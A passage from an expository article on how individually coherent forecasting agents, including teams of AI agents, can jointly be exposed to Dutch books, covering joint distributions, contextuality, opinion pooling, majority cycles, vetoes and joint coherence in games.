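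Checking larger groups of agents doesn't solve the problem in general. If an odd number of judges sit around a table, neighbouring votes can't all differ, because going once around the table must lead back to the first vote, which takes an even number of changes. With nine judges, nine agents can each give a probability of 0.9 that a different pair of neighbours will disagree. The outsider sells each agent a $1 bet on disagreement for $0.90, collecting $8.10 and owing at most $8. Any eight of the nine forecasts still fit a single distribution. The same bet works for any odd number of judges if the probabilities are close enough to one. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, a preprint from the company Tote AI, gives the corresponding result for rules that agents must satisfy with certainty. For every group size, there are sets of rules that can't all hold together, even though any group of that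 size can.

### Which probabilities fit

For the three judges, simple arithmetic shows which forecasts have a joint distribution. If we ignore which votes are yes and which are no, there are four possible outcomes: all three votes match, X stands alone, Y stands alone, or Z stands alone. Two judges differ when either of them stands alone, so adding the three pairs' probabilities of differing counts each lone-judge outcome twice. The probability that all three votes match must therefore be one minus half that sum. At 0.9 for each pair, this gives −0.35, which is impossible. A joint distribution requires that the three probabilities sum to at most 2 and that none of them exceeds the sum of the other two. When each vote is equally likely to be yes or no, these conditions are also sufficient.

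If each agent said 0.6 instead of 0.9, a joint distribution would exist. It would assign probability 0.1 to all three votes matching and 0.3 to each judge being the lone dissenter.

*On Joint Distributions, Counterfactual Values, and Hidden Variables in Relation to Contextuality* (2018) credits Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti with what seems to be the first analysis of this kind, in 1981. They scored one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and took the average product for each pair. With this scoring, a joint distribution exists only if the three averages sum to at least −1. The judges' averages are −0.8 each, which sum to −2.4. According to *Contextuality versus Incompatibility* (2020), the nineteenth-century logician George Boole had already derived the same condition.

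Agents with a common prior can still make these forecasts about the judges. Suppose they initially consider all eight combinations of votes equally likely. Each then receives a private report on whether its two judges will differ, and each report is independently right 90% of the time. An agent that receives the report "differ" raises its probability of a difference to 0.9 and still gives each judge a probability of 1/2. All three agents receive that report about 6% of the time. If they then shared their reports, each would lower its probability to about 0.66, and the sum would be just under 2. As with the two people who each watched one coin toss, the outsider would be exploiting the fact that the agents had not yet shared what they knew. But if the agents said 0.9 whatever they learned, they could not have a common prior, because the three tickets would then give the outsider a profit in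 every state.

### When agreement on the overlaps is enough

In 1962 the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved that tables that agree wherever they overlap always fit a joint distribution if their pattern of overlap has no cycles, in a sense defined below. He also proved that any pattern with a cycle allows tables that agree on every overlap but fit no joint distribution.

Suppose a fourth judge, W, joins the bench, and three agents forecast the pairs W and X, X and Y, and Y and Z, which form a chain. We can build a joint distribution by drawing the votes of W and X from the first agent's table, then Y's vote from the second agent's table given X's vote, and then Z's vote from the third agent's table given Y's vote. Each step reproduces one more agent's table and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, because neighbouring agents agree about the judge they share.

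The same method works whenever the agents can be ordered so that all the questions each new agent shares with the earlier ones are answered by a single earlier agent. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, describe a quick test for this, called Graham's algorithm. It crosses out any question that only one agent answers, removes any agent whose remaining questions another agent also answers, and repeats. If nothing is left, the pattern has no cycle and such an order exists. The test removes the whole chain, but it cannot start on the original three judges, because two agents forecast each judge and no agent covers another's pair.

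A cycle does not have to look like a ring. Suppose four questions each have the answer 0, 1 or 2, and each of four agents answers a different three of them. Three agents are certain that their three answers sum to a multiple of three, and the fourth is certain that its sum leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Each agent considers all the combinations it allows equally likely. Any two agents share two questions and assign the same probabilities to every pair of answers to them. But each question appears in three of the four sums, so the sums must add up to a multiple of three, while the agents' claims imply a total that leaves a remainder of one. Atserias and Kolaitis use this kind of arithmetic to prove that every pattern with a cycle allows such a conflict. Their proof also covers databases, where Catriel Beeri and colleagues found the same condition in 1983, apparently without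 knowing of Vorob'ev's work.

Vorob'ev's condition depends only on which questions the agents share, not on the probabilities they state, as Soares Barbosa (2014) emphasises in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages*. A cycle therefore makes the fault possible but not certain. The agents at 0.9 and the agents at 0.6 have the same pattern of overlaps, yet only one group has the fault. If agents disagree on an overlap, like the two who gave a single event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, their forecasts fit no joint distribution even when the pattern has no cycles.

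The theorem suggests exposing the fault by adding a fourth agent that forecasts all three judges' votes together. The pattern then has no cycle, because the fourth agent's questions include every pair the other agents forecast. If the fourth agent is coherent, its three probabilities of a pair differing sum to at most 2, while the original agents' probabilities sum to 2.7. At least one of the original agents must therefore differ from the fourth by 0.23 or more, and comparing those two agents would reveal this. Heng similarly argues that if every agent compares its work only with a central orchestrator that holds all the shared information, the overlaps form a tree and comparing two agents at a time is enough.

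### Contextuality

Physicists study the same mathematical problem under the name contextuality. The mathematician Ernst Specker illustrated it in 1960 with a parable, retold in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010). A seer asks his daughter's suitors to predict which of three closed boxes contain a gem. After each prediction, he has the suitor open two boxes that the suitor predicted were both full or both empty. One always turns out to be full and the other empty. Ordinary boxes couldn't behave like this, because at least two of the three must match. The story avoids a contradiction because nobody can open all three boxes. The daughter tries to open the last one and fails.

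Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, give a general account using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about assembling local pieces into a whole. They start with a set of measurements, some of which can be made together. Each group that can is a "context", with its own table of probabilities for the results, and the tables agree wherever contexts overlap. The tables are contextual when they have no "global section", meaning a joint distribution over the results of all the measurements that matches every table.

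To test for a global section, Abramsky and Brandenburger assign an unknown weight to each complete list of results. Each table entry gives one equation: the weights of the lists that match the entry must add up to its probability. A global section exists if the equations have a solution with no negative weights, which linear programming can check. The three judges give eight unknowns and twelve equations. If there is no such solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees a set of bets on which the agents lose as a group, such as the three tickets. Abramsky and Brandenburger also prove that tables which agree on their overlaps always have a solution if negative weights are allowed. For the judges, one solution gives a total weight of −0.35 to the lists where all three votes match and, for each judge, 0.45 to the lists where only that judge's vote differs from the other two.

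One of their examples comes from Bell's theorem, a result in quantum physics. Alice can measure *a* or *a*′, Bob can measure *b* or *b*′, and each result is 0 or 1. Suppose four agents each state the table for one combination of an Alice measurement and a Bob measurement. The relevant entries are:

- *a* and *b* are both 0, with probability 1/2;
- *a*′ is 1 and *b* is 0, with probability 1/8;
- *a* is 0 and *b*′ is 1, with probability 1/8;
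- *a*′ and *b*′ are both 0, with probability 1/8.

If *a* and *b* are both 0, at least one of the other three events must occur. An outsider can therefore sell a one-dollar ticket on the event with probability 1/2 for 50 cents and buy one-dollar tickets on the other three for 37.5 cents in total. Whenever the outsider has to pay a dollar, it also collects at least one, so it keeps at least 12.5 cents, provided that all four quantities have definite values and the tickets can be settled.

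That proviso fails in the physical case because nobody can make all four measurements on the same pair of particles. The four tickets could never all be settled, so the tables can be correct descriptions of what the experiments find. All three judges' votes, however, become known. If agents made the same forecasts about many cases, the votes within the three pairs would differ at most two thirds of the time on average, so at least one agent's forecast would be too high by 23 percentage points or more.

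The mathematics does not depend on physics. *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (Ellingsen, 2026) explains it with numbers in sealed envelopes. This independence also means that experiments that find contextuality in quantum systems are not evidence of how often separately trained AI models give forecasts like those of the three agents.

### One owner for each question

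A team of AI agents often has no overlaps to compare, because a planner gives each question to a single specialist. Kotawala studies this arrangement in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (May 2026), where the team's forecast is the list of the specialists' probabilities. The agents who forecast Adams's and Baker's chances in the election formed such a team. Each agent was coherent, but their combined probabilities were not.

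Kotawala's product-structure theorem shows that coherent agents are guaranteed to form a coherent team, whatever probabilities they state, if and only if no constraint links questions assigned to different agents. A constraint is a logical relation that rules out some combinations of probabilities, such as "exactly one of these candidates will win" or "this event happens only if those two both do".

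The three judges fit this framework if each agent owns the single question "Will my two judges vote differently?" Taken alone, each agent can coherently give any probability from 0 to 1, so the possible lists of three probabilities fill a cube. The lists that are coherent for the team fill a tetrahedron inside it, which has the four possible outcomes as its corners and takes up a third of the cube's volume. The point (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) lies in the cube but outside the tetrahedron.

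Kotawala defines the residual as the straight-line distance from the team's list of probabilities to the nearest coherent list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each question. The nearest coherent list for the judges is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), so the residual is about 0.40. Kotawala first replaces each agent's own answers with the nearest coherent ones, so any remaining residual comes from combining the agents and not from a fault in one of them.

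The proof that unlinked questions are safe uses this distance. If no constraint links different owners' questions, a list is coherent for the team whenever each owner's part is coherent. The squared distance to the nearest coherent list is then the sum of the squared distances for the separate parts. If every agent is coherent, these distances are all zero, so the residual is zero too. The result also follows from multiplying the agents' distributions together as if they were independent, which gives a joint distribution that matches all their forecasts.

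For the converse, suppose that some constraint crosses between owners. Then some list of probabilities satisfies every owner's own constraints but not the team's. If each owner holds its part of that list, every owner is coherent but the combined list is not. The combined list's distance from the set of coherent lists is positive because that set includes its boundary. This proves that coherent agents *can* form an incoherent team, not that they usually will. Linked questions may still receive probabilities that fit together, in which case the residual is zero. In Kotawala's experiments with four language models, the residual was positive for 33% to 94% of sets of linked questions, depending on the type of link.

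### How much an outsider can take

The residual also limits the outsider's guaranteed profit. If a team answers *m* questions and the outsider trades at most one $1 ticket on each, that profit in dollars is at most √*m* times the residual. Kotawala proves this for the four types of link in the experiments: a statement and its negation, "and", "or", and a list of outcomes of which exactly one occurs.

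The argument for the bound starts with an outsider that is sure to make at least *d* dollars. It must also expect to make at least *d* under every probability distribution, including one that yields the nearest coherent list. If the agents had quoted the probabilities on that list, the outsider would expect to break even under that distribution. All of its expected profit therefore comes from the differences between the quoted probabilities and the nearest coherent ones, so *d* is at most the sum of the absolute differences. For *m* probabilities, that sum is at most √*m* times the residual, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

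| Link between the questions | Owners' probabilities | Residual | Bound | Largest sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two events happens | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.14 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| The third event is "both of the others" | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.12 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| The third event is "both of the others" | 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.14 | $0.24 | $0.20 |
| At most two of three pairs can differ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

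When the owners say 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the outsider sells tickets on the first two events for a total of $1.50 and buys one on both happening for 30 cents. Its net payout is never more than a dollar, so it keeps at least 20 cents. When they say 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, it sells the ticket on both events for 60 cents and buys the one on the first event for 40 cents. Here the actual profit is below the bound because the outsider doesn't need a ticket on the second event.

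The limit applies only to bets of a fixed size. An outsider that could sell a hundred tickets at the same prices would make a hundred times as much. A team with a small residual is therefore safe only if it also limits its stakes.

### Averaging complete forecasts

A team can avoid the fault by asking every agent all the questions and averaging their answers. If each agent's answers are coherent, the averages are too, because they are the probabilities that result from picking an agent at random and drawing the outcome from its distribution. In the judges' case, every agent would have to forecast all three votes. A coherent agent's probabilities for the three pairs sum to at most 2, so the averages do too.

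The agents can have different weights, but each agent's weight must stay the same across all linked questions. Assigning each question to one owner is a weighted average that gives the owner all the weight. Because the weights then change from one question to the next, the average no longer corresponds to choosing one agent at random and using all its forecasts, so it is no longer guaranteed to be coherent. A team that gives specialists extra weight in their own fields can therefore become incoherent again.

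Averaging, like an orchestrator's distribution, protects the team only if the agents stop betting at their own probabilities. This protection is guaranteed only for bets placed at one time, because averaging can fail once new evidence arrives.

The main drawback of averaging forecasts is the number of queries. With *k* agents and *m* questions, averaging takes *km* answers, while assigning each question to one agent takes *m*. With four agents and eight questions, that is 32 answers instead of eight. Teams use specialists largely to avoid these extra queries.

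Kotawala proposes replacing the team's probabilities with the nearest coherent list, which requires no further questions to the agents. For the judges, this would change each 0.9 to 2/3. But someone must first write down every link between the questions, which is feasible when a planner assigns them in a fixed format and much harder when the links are implicit in free-form text. Averaging doesn't require writing down the links, as long as each agent's own answers are consistent with them.

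## Sequences of trades: private information, pooling and voting

A common prior rules out any bet from which every agent expects to gain in every state, but it does not by itself protect a team whose agents trade one after another at their stated probabilities. *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) describes a team that seems certain to lose a dollar this way, although its members share a prior and make no mistake about the evidence.

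### Three hats

Three players put on hats in the dark. Each hat is black or white, which is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. All of this is common knowledge. The players share their winnings, so each wants the group to make as much as possible.

The statement "the hats are not all the same colour" is true in six of the eight equally likely arrangements, so in the dark everyone gives it a probability of 3/4. An outsider sells the group a $3 ticket that pays $4 if the statement is true.

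When the lights come on, a player who sees two different colours knows that the statement is true. A player who sees two matching hats gives it a probability of 1/2, because it now depends only on the colour of their own hat. At least one player always sees two matching hats. The outsider offers to buy an identical ticket for $2, which seems fair to any player whose probability is 1/2, and picks a seller at random if several volunteer. The two tickets cancel, so the outsider keeps $1.

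The trades can also be simultaneous. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, add a fourth agent, Diana, who has no hat and cannot see the others' hats. The outsider can sell her a ticket at 3/4 while buying one from a player at 1/2.

### Being chosen is evidence

The flaw is in the second trade. Suppose that Alice sees two matching hats, and that everyone who sees two matching hats volunteers to sell. If the statement is true, the other two players know it and stay back, so the outsider is certain to choose Alice. If the statement is false, all three volunteer and Alice has one chance in three. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the statement is true, given that the outsider chooses Alice, is

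(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

At that probability the ticket is worth $3, so Alice should not sell it for $2. If she insists on $3, the outsider no longer makes a profit.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe the error. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the price at which a rational agent will trade can differ from its probability. Schwarz, in *The puzzle of the hats*, objects that they have misdescribed the offer, because the outsider offers Alice a sale that goes through only if it chooses her. She has a 1/2 probability of being chosen and losing $2, and a 1/6 probability of being chosen and gaining $2, so volunteering costs her 67 cents on average. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post identifies this as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize.

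Either way, the theorem about common priors holds, because Alice expects to lose on the trade she would actually make. But the scheme would still exploit an agent programmed to trade whenever a price matches its stated probability, however accurate that probability was.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also work out what players who care about the group's total should do. If the others volunteer whenever they see matching hats, Alice's decision matters only when the statement is true, and then volunteering costs the group $2, so she should refuse. But the others can reason in the same way, and if they all refuse, Alice learns nothing from being chosen. She then expects to break even by selling and has no reason to change her mind, so nobody selling is an equilibrium. In their later paper, they identify another equilibrium, in which everyone volunteers whatever they see, since no single refusal would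 stop the sale. They dismiss it as fragile because, if the others might not volunteer, a player who knows that the ticket will pay risks a loss by volunteering, with no chance of a gain.

Raising the outsider's offer to $2.67 changes the best response. The outsider would still make 33 cents if it could be sure of a seller. But a lone volunteer who sees matching hats now expects to earn the group 67 cents, so it's no longer best for everyone to hold back. Judged before the lights come on, the second trade would be worth the following to the group:

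| Who volunteers on seeing two matching hats | Group's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Every such player | −$0.33 |
| One player named in advance | +$0.33 |
| Each such player, with probability 0.29 | +$0.14 |

The last row is the equilibrium when the players can't confer beforehand. In the last two rows the outsider may find no seller, so it has no sure profit. A team can therefore protect itself by naming one trader. It could also let its members share what they see, since any two players together can see all three hats.

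This defence works only if several agents might be willing to make the trade. If a husband and wife simply have different probabilities, and only one of them would sell at the outsider's price, the seller learns nothing from being chosen. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the Dutch book succeeds in that case.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also suggest that agents should adopt a colleague's expected future opinion only if the colleague shares their prior, reasons well and will have all the evidence available to the group. In the dark, everyone knows that some player will soon have more evidence and a probability of 1/2. The right probability for now is still 3/4, because that player will lack evidence that the others have.

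Voting raises a similar problem. Suppose that members of an expedition search separately for okapis, which are hard to spot but easy to recognise, and then vote on whether any live in the area. Under majority rule, a member's vote matters only if the others are evenly split, in which case many of them have probably seen an okapi. Even a member who saw nothing may therefore do better to vote yes. But if everyone reasons this way, the group will vote yes even when nobody has seen an okapi. Bovens and Rabinowicz propose that members who saw nothing vote yes with some intermediate probability, or that the group require fewer yes votes and let everyone vote honestly.

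### Averaging when evidence arrives

A team could instead trade at a single price, the average of its agents' probabilities. If the weights are fixed, this average is coherent at any one time, but it can update incorrectly when the agents learn something.

Suppose two agents consider an event *E* that will be settled tomorrow and an event *H* that will be settled later. Agent 1 gives *E* a probability of 0.8, and gives *H* a probability of 0.9 if *E* happens. Agent 2's numbers are 0.2 and 0.1. The team averages the agents' probabilities with equal weights, so it gives *E* a probability of 0.5. It gives "*E* and *H*" the average of 0.8 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.1, which is 0.37. Its probability for *H* given *E* is therefore 0.37/0.5, or 0.74. But if *E* happens and both agents update, the average of their new probabilities for *H* is 0.5.

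An outsider can exploit the change with three trades:

- Today it sells the team, for 74 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if *H* happens, with a full refund if *E* does not happen.
- Today it also sells the team, for 12 cents, a ticket that pays 24 cents if *E* happens.
- If *E* happens, it buys a one-dollar ticket on *H* from the team for 50 cents.

| Outcome | Ticket on *H* given *E* | Ticket on *E* | Later purchase | Outsider's total |
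|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* and *H* happen | −0.26 | −0.12 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| *E* happens, *H* does not | +0.74 | −0.12 | −0.50 | +0.12 |
| *E* does not happen | 0 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |

Each price is fair by the team's own average at the time of the trade, but the outsider makes 12 cents in every outcome.

The team can prevent this by multiplying each agent's weight by the probability that the agent gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. After *E*, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the new average for *H* is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The outsider would then have to pay 74 cents to buy back the ticket it sold for 74 cents. It is left with only the ticket on *E*, which loses it 12 cents if *E* happens and gains it 12 cents if not. If we again think of the average as a random choice of agent, the new weights reflect that the chosen agent is more likely to be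 one that expected *E* once *E* has happened.

In *Opinion Pooling* (2025), Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Howard Raiffa, who published it in 1968. They also cite Albert Madansky's 1964 theorem that two agents can keep fixed weights without a conflict only if one agent has all the weight, or they agree about the probability of *E*, or they agree about the probability of *H* given *E*. Elkin and Pettigrew think changing the weights is reasonable. For example, if two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and the newspaper reports that it did, the one who expected the win now has the better record. In practice, the team must keep a record of past forecasts, because the agents' current probabilities aren't enough to determine the weights.

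The loss can occur even if every agent approves of the first trade. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) gives an example in which half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverses these numbers. Everyone considers the two factories' success independent. A stockbroker charges the company $20,000 for a gamble that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every board member gives that outcome a probability of 5/9, which makes the gamble worth about $20,560, so the company buys it.

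A year later, the anvil factory fails. The broker now charges $18,000 for a gamble that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability of that is 1/2, so it values the gamble at $18,500 and buys again. It has now paid $38,000 in total, and exactly one of the gambles will pay $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a matching gamble on the balloon factory's success. Under its rule, the board would have to make these trades even if the broker had announced the whole plan in advance.

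Changing the weights prevents this loss as well. The members who doubted the anvil factory would get two thirds of the weight, and they think the balloon factory will probably succeed. The pooled probability that the balloon factory fails would drop to 4/9, so the second gamble would be worth only about $16,440 and the board would refuse it.

### Logarithmic pooling

Another solution is logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the agents' probabilities for each complete outcome and then rescales the results to sum to one. For two agents, the geometric mean is the square root of the product. If all the agents condition on the same evidence, the team gets the same answer whether it pools before or after they update. This also holds for inconclusive evidence if it changes every agent's odds by the same factors. For example, the pooled probability of *H* given *E* is 0.5 before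 *E* happens, and the pooled probability of *H* is 0.5 afterwards.

The board example shows a drawback of this stability. There are four outcomes, depending on which factories succeed. Half of the members give "only anvils" 4/9 and "only balloons" 1/9, the other half reverse these, and everyone gives 2/9 to both succeeding and 2/9 to both failing. All four geometric means are 2/9, so each outcome gets a pooled probability of 1/4. The pooled chance that exactly one factory succeeds is therefore 1/2, although every member puts it at 5/9. The board would value the first gamble at $18,500 and turn it down, against the unanimous opinion of its members.

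The conflict extends beyond logarithmic pooling. Russell and colleagues prove that no pooling rule for two agents can simultaneously treat them equally, preserve every probability they agree on, and always give the same result whether the team pools before or after conditioning. Averaging with changing weights avoids the conflict only because it uses the agents' past forecasts as well as their current probabilities.

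The result of logarithmic pooling also depends on how finely the team divides the possibilities. Suppose the two agents give *H* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whether or not *E* happens. If the team distinguishes three outcomes (*E* with *H*, *E* without *H*, and no *E*), the pooled probability of *E* is 0.375. If it also splits "no *E*" by whether *H* happens, the pooled probability of *E* rises to 0.5, though neither agent has changed its mind about *E*. A team that used different divisions for different questions could quote both prices for a bet on *E*, and an outsider could buy at the lower and sell at the higher.

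If one agent gives an outcome zero probability, so does the pool. One mistaken agent can therefore rule out the truth, but this property can also be useful. If the hat players reported their probabilities for all eight arrangements, each would give zero probability to those that contradict what they see, and only the actual arrangement would survive. Averaging the same reports would still give some weight to false arrangements.

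### Majorities and vetoes

Some teams vote on trades instead of combining probabilities. Suppose three agents rank three contracts, X, Y and Z:

- Agent 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Agent 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Agent 3 prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Each agent's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

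The team starts with X and decides each swap by majority vote. An outsider offers Z for X, then Y for Z, then X for Y, and charges each agent a dollar per swap. Agents 2 and 3 approve the first swap, agents 1 and 2 the second, and agents 1 and 3 the third. The team ends up with X again, and every agent is three dollars poorer. None of these agents had a chance of coming out ahead, unlike the agents who bet at 0.7 and 0.4. Each agent voted against one of the swaps, and none would have paid for all three on its own.

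Foresight would limit the agents' losses, as it would for the job candidate with cyclic preferences. Suppose that the agents know the three offers in advance, that any refusal ends the offers, and that each agent cares more about which contract the team holds than about a dollar. Agents 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so they would accept the first swap and refuse the second, and each agent would pay only one fee.

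If every agent has a veto, the group makes none of the pump's swaps, because at least one agent opposes each of them. John Wentworth defended this kind of arrangement in *Why Subagents?* (2019), using the example of a committee that chooses a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and any change requires unanimous consent, so the committee won't swap either pizza for the other. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is willing to swap freely between them. Wentworth argues that such a committee can't be led through a series of trades back to where it started, and that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options.

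Vetoes also block Dutch books. If agents at 0.7 and 0.4 must both approve every trade, the team will buy a one-dollar ticket only below 40 cents and sell one only above 70 cents. The accepted trades can't lose money in every outcome as long as at least one agent with a veto is coherent, because every trade looks favourable to that agent. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a form of pooling that leads to the same prices. It keeps the agents' probabilities as a set instead of reducing them to a single number, and uses the lowest as the team's maximum buying price and the highest as its minimum selling price.

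The main objection to vetoes is that they waste opportunities, and Wentworth came to accept it. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) credits the change of mind to Nate Soares and gives an example with two people, John and David, who share a pizza:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities that leave anchovy as likely as before. This would replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which benefits both. The post argues that groups therefore have a reason to make such contracts until they behave like a single agent with complete preferences.

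*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is about whether a group should only avoid money pumps or also take every certain gain. One speaker expects many real systems to do the first but few to do the second, while the other expects sufficiently competent traders to do both. For a team that only wants protection from sure losses, avoiding money pumps is enough. The argument for contracts is also incomplete for agents that lack a shared distribution, because it assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about which pizzas people will offer them. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although the post suggests that bets or insurance between them might restore a deal.

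Gustafsson challenges incomplete preferences more directly. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending with something worse than it started with. The agent could adopt a policy of refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Gustafsson replies that once the agent holds B, it can no longer have A, so having had A earlier gives it no reason to refuse A−. This reply assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. A committee that always keeps what it has when its members disagree escapes this pump because it refuses to swap A for B.

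### Learning with a wrong model

Agents can also lose money because they misunderstand how their evidence arises. Economists call a learner misspecified if it assigns the wrong probabilities to the evidence it would see in each possible state. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that receives a series of discoveries and is offered a bet after each one. The paper distinguishes losses that happen whatever the agent discovers from losses that are certain only on average.

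An agent avoids the first kind exactly when it updates each belief from the previous one by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. It can do this with a wrong model of the evidence and still be safe. Avoiding the second kind takes more. Whatever the agent might discover, its beliefs must all follow from the same prior and the correct probabilities of the evidence. (In general, the prior can be an ordered list of distributions, with each used only if the evidence has ruled out those before it.)

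In their example, Larry wants to see fireworks, which are at the square, the marina or the park. Three buses run in a fixed order, one to each place, and Larry takes whichever comes first. Each bus is equally likely to come first, wherever the fireworks are. If he finds no fireworks, he becomes convinced that they are where the previous bus went. At the marina, he would accept a bet that wins $9 if they are at the square and loses $10 if they are at the park. For the same stakes, he would accept a bet at the park that wins if they are at the marina and loses if they are at the square, and a bet at the square that wins if they are at the park and loses if they are at the marina.

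Larry might win, since he takes only one bus. But suppose three people who think like Larry each take a different bus. Wherever the fireworks are, one person finds them, another wins $9 and the third loses $10, so the group is certain to lose a dollar. Catonini and Lanzani apply the same reasoning to a large population whose members make different discoveries. There, a loss that an individual suffers only on average becomes an aggregate loss in every state. A single agent that faced the same situation many times would also lose in the long run.

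The passengers could form these beliefs because they have different priors, or because they share a prior and wrongly think that the buses' timing depends on where the fireworks are. In either case their beliefs form a loop. One passenger thinks the square is more likely than the park, another the park more likely than the marina, and the third the marina more likely than the square. If they all used the correct probabilities for the buses, no single prior could produce all three beliefs.

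The outsider in this example has no inside information and offers each passenger a bet that depends only on where that passenger got off. Catonini and Lanzani contrast this with a 2015 result by Chen and colleagues, in which the bookmaker can choose its bets after seeing what every agent has learned. Such a bookmaker can profit even from careful agents with a common prior, like the two people who each watched one coin toss, because it knows more than any of them.

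Copies of one AI model could be in the passengers' position, all starting with the same belief, that the fireworks are probably where the bus before *mine* went. But if the copies always take one bus each, this belief can't be right on average for all of them, so they have no common prior about who is on which bus. Using identical models therefore doesn't guarantee a common prior. Catonini and Lanzani suggest that populations become divided in this way when their members don't share their experiences, which is a reason to collect feedback from every member.

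## Is a sure loss to the group a fault in anyone?

Coherent agents can lose money as a group whatever happens, and some people conclude that agents without a common prior are irrational. They reason that if accepting bets that are certain to lose shows a fault in a single agent, then a certain loss to a group should show a fault in the group, and that its members could have avoided the loss by sharing a prior.

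The original argument is persuasive because a single incoherent agent can add up its own bets and see that it will lose. The extension to groups lacks this feature, because either of the agents with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 could learn everything about the outsider's scheme and still expect to gain five cents. The loss appears only when their accounts are added together, and neither agent has any evident reason to care about that total.

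### Betting in bad company

Suppose one agent is certain that every coin will land heads, and another is certain that every coin will land tails. Both are coherent, because certainty breaks no law of probability. A third agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 and accepts a bet that wins $3 on tails and loses $2 on heads, from which it expects to gain 50 cents. The outsider then offers the agent certain of heads a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $4 on tails.

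| Coin | Third agent | Agent certain of heads | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Tails | +3 | −4 | +1 |

The third agent made a good bet, yet it now belongs to a group that is certain to lose money. The same could happen to any agent that bets on a coin, or on anything else, without checking who else is betting. For example, an outsider could take $100 for certain from the two extreme agents while a third agent bets the outsider $5 that gravity will still work tomorrow. The three together would lose at least $95, even if the third agent won its bet.

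Defenders of the argument reply that it applies only to rational agents, which would not give zero probability to a coin landing tails. But an agent that gives tails one chance in a million would accept the same bet. To exclude that agent, the defenders need a standard for which coherent priors are reasonable, and the group's loss doesn't provide one.

Their better reply is that some agents do have a reason to care about the sum. Agents that repeatedly work together form a coalition, which is weaker if it can't act as one agent. The agents at 0.7 and 0.4 could have bet with each other at 55 cents and kept between them the 20 cents that went to the outsider. On this view, the group's failing is that it missed a trade.

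Making the trade need not change what either agent believes. Suppose each has $100 and, unlike the agents so far, values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to its wealth. Agent 1 buys about 61 one-dollar tickets on the event from agent 2 at 55 cents each. It then has about $127 if the event happens and $67 if it does not. An extra dollar is now worth more to it if the event does not happen, so it will pay only 55 cents per dollar of payout on a small further bet, although it still gives the event a probability of 0.7. Agent 2 has about $73 if the event happens and $133 if it does not, and it values a small further bet at the same price. An outsider who arrives later cannot exploit them because their prices no longer differ.

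Economists call such prices risk-neutral probabilities. In *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*, the decision theorist Robert Nau applies the common prior assumption to them instead of to the players' actual beliefs. An observer then needs to know only which small side bets the players would accept. In slides for *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, Nau adds that any group that could still make its members better off by trading offers a riskless profit, provided the opportunity is public and trading is cheap. A sure loss to the group is therefore evidence that its members could have gained from a trade they didn't make, but it doesn't follow that they should have held the same beliefs.

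### Joint coherence

The most developed case for judging the group as a whole comes from game theory. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) imagine an observer who bets with all the players of a game. They assume that a player who chooses one strategy over another would accept a bet that pays the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. An outcome is "jointly coherent" if the observer cannot combine such bets to make money in that outcome without risking a loss in another.

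In one of their examples, a row player and a column player choose at the same time. The table gives the players' winnings in dollars, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

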